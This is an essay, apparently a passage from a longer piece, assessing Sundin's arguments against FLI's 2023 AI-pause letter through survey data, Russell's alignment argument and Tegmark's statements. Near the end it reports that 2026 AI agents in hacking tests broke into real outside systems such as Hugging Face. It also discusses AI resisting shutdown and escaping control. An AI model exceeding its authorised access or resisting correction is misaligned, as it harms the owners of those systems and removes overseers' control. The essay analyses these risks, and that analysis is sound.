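Sundin also compared the alarm about AI to the alarm before the year 2000. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900, and some people expected power cuts and falling aircraft. Very little happened on New Year's Day, which can make the experts' warnings look unfounded.

But companies and governments had spent several hundred billion dollars repairing the millennium bug, and it did cause harm where they missed it. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome risk results. Countries such as Italy and South Korea prepared much less and also had few problems, which suggests that part of the money was wasted. This evidence is hard to interpret, though, because those countries used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. The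 alarm was probably exaggerated, but it was about a real fault.

The comparison supports neither Sundin's nor FLI's case about AI. Engineers knew what the fault was, when it would occur and how to test a repair, but nobody knows these things about the loss of control that FLI feared. The engineers also fixed the fault without anyone halting computer production.

Sundin's claim that AI had done little actual harm was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now, at least for chatbots. (Older and simpler systems had already done serious damage. For example, Dutch tax authorities had used a risk-scoring algorithm while wrongly accusing thousands of families of benefit fraud.) In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted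 hacks*. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) linked many of them to AI. In December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world.

The British agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. The attacks still amount to much more than "few actual harms". They count mainly against Sundin's advice to hold off on regulation, and less against his criticism of the pause, because a six-month pause in 2023 might only have delayed the same attacks until 2027. A pause would have done more only if the laboratories had used it to agree on safeguards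 that made their models harder to misuse. Even then, many attackers now use cheap open models whose developers might never have taken part.

Using past harms as the test is also problematic, because FLI warned about systems that did not yet exist, and GPT-4's harmlessness is only weak evidence about them. Waiting for harm before regulating works well when the harm arrives gradually and people can repair it.

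### Is slow progress the greater danger?

Sundin bases his examples on a more general argument from David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who wrote *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch holds that problems are inevitable but soluble, and that people solve them by creating knowledge. Many future dangers are unforeseeable, so the best protection is to have as much knowledge and wealth as possible when they arrive. Past societies that tried to stay safe by avoiding change mostly perished, often for lack of knowledge that would have saved them. A society that slows down to avoid one imagined danger therefore stays exposed to all the others for longer.

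This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it is much weaker against a six-month delay. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that natural events such as asteroids and supervolcanoes will destroy humanity's future at about one in 10,000 per century. Six months is a two-hundredth of a century, so the added risk would be around one in two million. Delay does much more harm by prolonging disease and poverty, but that harm belongs in the calculation of lost benefits above. For a short pause to create a large long-term danger, Sundin again has to assume that it would become permanent.

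The argument also does not settle the order in which people should build things. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, has argued for what he calls differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Someone can want vaccines, asteroid defences and AI as soon as possible and still want methods for controlling powerful AI to be ready before the AI is.

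Deutsch answers that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. A committee that tries to put inventions in the right order will therefore often get it wrong, and people may only learn how to control a new kind of machine by building it and correcting their mistakes. Much of the safety work on language models has required language models to study. But FLI's case for a pause was that a mistake with sufficiently powerful AI might leave nobody to correct it.

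## Quillette, March 2024: is the danger only speculation?

Sundin's last article on the pause is an excerpt from *The Centaur's Edge*, a book he wrote with the chatbot WALL-Y. On the day Quillette published it, FLI marked the letter's anniversary with a post by co-founder Anthony Aguirre. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote of "massive risks" from an "out-of-control and unregulated race". Sundin took the opposite view in his standfirst, that being able to imagine a disaster does not mean it will happen.

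The pause letter does not depend on a disaster being certain, only on its being likely enough to justify a six-month delay. Sundin's complaint about stories of AI takeover is fair, because they can be vivid and detailed without being likely. Every added detail makes a story less likely, even when it makes the story more convincing. To be more than a daydream, a forecast needs a reason to expect the event, and preferably something people could observe beforehand if that reason were sound.

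Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose book Häggström had recommended to Sundin, offers such a reason. People may give a machine a goal that does not match what they value. A sufficiently capable machine will then protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Russell adds that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining ones to extreme values. Suppose a town has ten units of water to divide between a factory, *x*, and its inhabitants, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 10. A program told only to maximise *x* will choose *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, leaving the inhabitants without water, because its objective does not include *y*.

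AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put this argument to machine-learning researchers. Only 4 per cent thought it pointed to no real problem, and 82 per cent rated the problem at least moderately important. But 40 per cent thought work on it less valuable than work on other problems in AI, while 27 per cent thought it more valuable. Most of these researchers would reject Sundin's word "fantasy", but many might share his priorities.

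In his last reply in Aftonbladet, Sundin had given a different reason for calm, writing that GPT-4 could not think and was "not intelligent, not even a little". Häggström answered on his blog that the usual arguments for this would rule out human intelligence too. One of them is that a language model only predicts the next word. Häggström's reply was that this describes how developers train it, and that by the same logic evolution "trained" people only to reproduce, yet a road-safety adviser who recommends seat belts is not trying to procreate. This is a good reply to the argument about prediction, but only GPT-4's performance could show that it was intelligent.

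Moa Johansson, a colleague of Häggström's at Chalmers, was a more careful sceptic. She told GU Journal's *AI* that ChatGPT was nowhere near general intelligence and that enlarging a neural network would not necessarily produce superintelligence. Later systems can count for or against her claim, because it concerns how far AI was from general intelligence. By October 2026 Le Monde was running the headline "They have annihilated my field of research" over an article about OpenAI and mathematicians. Klainerman (2026) cites the article in a note to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Whether the machines "really" think makes little difference to a mathematician in that position, or to Russell's argument, which concerns the quality of a machine's decisions.

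### The zero per cent estimate

In a Twitter discussion after the Aftonbladet exchange, Sundin also estimated a "0% risk" that AGI would destroy humanity. According to Häggström, when Sundin was asked what he based this on, he said that humanity would avoid letting that happen.

Sundin's explanation depends on people taking precautions, so it is a strange basis for rejecting them. Let *r* be the risk if people do not take adequate precautions and *c* the chance that they do. If adequate precautions remove the danger entirely, the overall risk is (1 − *c*) × *r*. In Sundin's explanation, *c* is 100 per cent, so the overall risk is zero however large *r* is. If *c* is only 95 per cent and *r* is 20 per cent, the overall risk is one per cent.

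At the other extreme, Klainerman notes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70 per cent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That is an estimate of *r*, while Sundin's zero is an estimate of the whole product. Someone could consistently hold both views, and should then strongly favour precautions.

Perhaps Sundin meant that the precautions would come without a pause. Companies do not want to lose control of their products, and governments usually respond when something goes wrong. That would fit the shared safety protocols in his counter-letter. But it is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave, and being certain of it would take a great deal of evidence. It is also hard to reconcile with his description of the danger as a fantasy, because a fantasy would require no precautions. Häggström replied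 that he hoped for the same outcome Sundin described, but that denying the risk was a poor way to encourage the work needed to achieve it.

### What Tegmark said on the radio

In Quillette, Sundin again quoted Tegmark's prediction that AI would "probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". Tegmark had made the prediction on 1 August 2023 in *Sommar*, a Swedish radio series in which well-known guests talk about their lives. Sundin commented that the prediction came with "no ifs or buts" and no mention of a ten per cent risk, "just the promise of certain doom".

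Häggström confirmed that the quotation was authentic and the translation fine, then went through the rest of the broadcast. Tegmark had said *antagligen* ("probably"), not "certainly". Less than half a minute later, Tegmark asked what people could do today to change direction towards "a more hopeful and inspiring future". He compared extinction through AI to a child riding a bicycle off a cliff despite repeated warnings, and said that if humanity avoided the cliff, its future could be much better than its past. Near the end, he described what a superintelligence under human control might achieve and said he campaigned partly to preserve those possibilities.

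So "certain doom" is wrong, and "no ifs or buts" is wrong about the programme as a whole. Tegmark was forecasting that disaster is likely if we stay on the present course, which can change. Sundin quoted the forecast without that condition.

Sundin was partly right, though. "Probably" normally means more than 50 per cent, a far more frightening claim than the ten per cent Tegmark had cited from other researchers that spring. The hopeful passages do not lower that figure, because they describe what happens if people act differently. A listener who switched off after two minutes would have heard something close to what Sundin reported. Häggström accused Sundin of simply lying and of gambling that Quillette's readers knew no Swedish. The broadcast shows that Sundin misrepresented Tegmark, but not whether he did so knowingly.

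In the same post, Häggström also accused Sundin of continuing to "grossly misrepresent" Häggström's thought experiment about Lex Luthor, the Superman villain, even after a long email exchange about it in December 2023. He set out neither his own version nor Sundin's, so readers cannot judge the complaint from the post.

### Secret projects and open competition

Sundin also criticized Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). It opens with a story about the Omega Team, a group inside a company that secretly builds a superhuman AI called Prometheus, uses it to make a fortune and gradually takes over the world. Sundin objected that real AI is built openly and in competition, so no group could get that far ahead unnoticed.

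The part about competition has held up well, since several American companies are close to one another and the Chinese developers are only months behind them. The part about openness has held up less well. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was so worried about the hacking abilities of its model Mythos that it delayed the general release and gave the model only to selected corporations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. For a time, a few companies had an ability that everybody else lacked. Anthropic was still far from being the Omega Team, because it told the world about the model and gave it to outsiders so that they could prepare defences.

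Even if the objection were entirely right, the danger would remain. In the opening story the Omega Team keeps control of Prometheus, and the threat is what the team does with its power. Rival companies make that kind of takeover harder, but they do nothing to stop a machine escaping its makers' control, which FLI thought competitive pressure made more likely. On the radio Tegmark called this pressure "Moloch", a name that writers on AI risk use for competition that drives everyone towards a result nobody wants. Sundin presented competition as a safeguard without answering the argument that it increased the risk.

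### Do half of AI researchers see a ten per cent risk?

If the danger were pure speculation, we would expect the people who build AI to dismiss it. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) claimed that half of AI researchers see at least a ten per cent chance of AI causing human extinction. Sundin replied on 9 May with *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), which called the claim a factoid, an invented or assumed statement presented as fact. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, recommended the article the next day. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, and Maria Gunther, a science journalist at the Swedish daily Dagens Nyheter, also criticised the figure, and Tegmark defended it.

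The figure comes from the 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them answered at least part of the survey. AI Impacts asked how probable it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was ten per cent, so at least half of those who answered gave ten per cent or more. Tegmark's summary left out disempowerment. It also left out a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, for which the median was five per cent.

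Only 162 people, 3.8 per cent of everyone invited, answered the question Tegmark relied on, and "four per cent" became a stock criticism of the survey. The survey's response rate was 17 per cent. The organisers showed each question to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short, so most of the other 576 never saw this one. In *FAQ*, Katja Grace reports that in the following year's survey an average of 96 per cent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace leads the surveys and has an interest in defending them, but on this point the critics had confused being left out of a random draw with refusing to answer.

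A sample of 162 is precise enough for a newspaper article. For a share near one half, the standard error is 50 per cent divided by the square root of 162, or about 3.9 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is nearly twice that, 7.7 points, so chance alone would leave the true share between about 42 and 58 per cent.

But the calculation assumes that the participants were a random sample of those invited, and 83 per cent of those invited did not take part. If all of the non-participants would have given less than ten per cent, the true share would be about 9 per cent. If all of them would have given more, it would be about 91 per cent. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range requires evidence about the people who did not take part, which the 162 answers cannot provide.

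Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to a later round of the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she speculated that surveys like this attract junior people and those keen to be heard. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that seniority had little effect on the answers. According to Grace, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95 per cent of those who started that survey reached its last page. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of five per cent, the same as everyone else. This makes it hard to believe that worried activists produced the result, although it supports a median of five per cent more than it supports Tegmark's ten.

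The 2023 survey was also much larger, with 2,778 respondents. Of the 661 who answered the question about losing control, 51 per cent gave at least a ten per cent chance. With two other wordings, the share was 47 and 41 per cent. When Grace and colleagues asked about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with extinction as the example, it was 38 per cent. Tegmark had picked the wording with the highest result. It would have been fairer, and almost as alarming, to say "between two fifths and half".

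Sundin could have made a stronger case from these surveys' results than from their sample size. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that a quarter of respondents, like Sundin, gave an extremely bad outcome no chance at all. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55 per cent attributed people's worries about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research. Researchers can evidently see a real chance of catastrophe and still not want to slow down. When the organisers asked what speed of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, only 5 per cent chose "much slower" and 30 per cent "somewhat slower", while 39 per cent wanted progress to go faster.

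Building AI and forecasting are also different skills. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karger and others in which 88 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in prediction contests, gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 per cent. The lower number is a good reason to distrust Tegmark's "probably", but it does not make the risk negligible. On the invented figures in the discussion of Expressen, a pause was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 16,000. If that chance is 0.38 per cent, a pause would have to remove about a sixtieth of it.

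### The break-ins of 2026

Sundin had told Aftonbladet's readers that the danger was a fantasy "not based on any facts". There was indeed little evidence for it in 2023. OpenAI had asked outside testers whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and they concluded that it probably could not yet.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude models had also entered real outside systems during hacking tests.

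These incidents fit Russell's argument. While working on a task, the agents gained access they were not meant to have. Researchers had not thought such behaviour especially likely. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that AI systems might have in 2043, and taking actions to attain power was the only one that the median respondent rated below an even chance.

The incidents still fall far short of extinction. The agents were being tested on hacking, so breaking in was close to what their developers had asked them to do. To threaten humanity, a machine would also have to resist being switched off, keep itself running and overcome organised opposition, and the break-ins are no evidence that any current system could do that.

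How much such incidents should change someone's mind depends on where that person started. Suppose they are three times as likely if Russell is right about advanced AI as if he is wrong. Someone who gave his theory a 1 per cent chance should then raise it to about 3 per cent, and someone who gave it 50 per cent should raise it to 75. The trouble with an estimate of exactly 0 per cent is that no incident can raise it, because three times zero is still zero.

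### A pause or a stop?

Sundin suspected that Tegmark really wanted AI development to stop and that the six months were only a beginning. At least one signatory, Häggström, openly wanted more than the letter asked for. Days after it appeared, he told GU Journal that "of course a pause is not enough". He also supported Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite international ban.

FLI's position became clearer on 22 October 2025, when it published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The *Statement* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It does not mention six months or any other period. Stuart Russell, who signed, said this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

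Russell's description is accurate, just as it is accurate to say that a law against selling untested medicines does not ban medicine. But a drug company can test a new medicine on a few volunteers before selling it. It is much less clear how anyone could show that a superintelligence is controllable without building one, or something very close to it. Consensus will also be hard to reach, because a quarter of researchers see no chance of an extremely bad outcome and nearly half see at least a ten per cent chance. A prohibition on these terms might last for decades, and laboratories that say they aim to build superintelligence would be right to read it as an order to stop.

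Sundin was therefore largely right about the duration. He was wrong if he meant that Tegmark wanted to end AI development, since the statement covers only superintelligence. Tegmark had even said on the radio that he looked forward to superintelligence, provided that people could control it.
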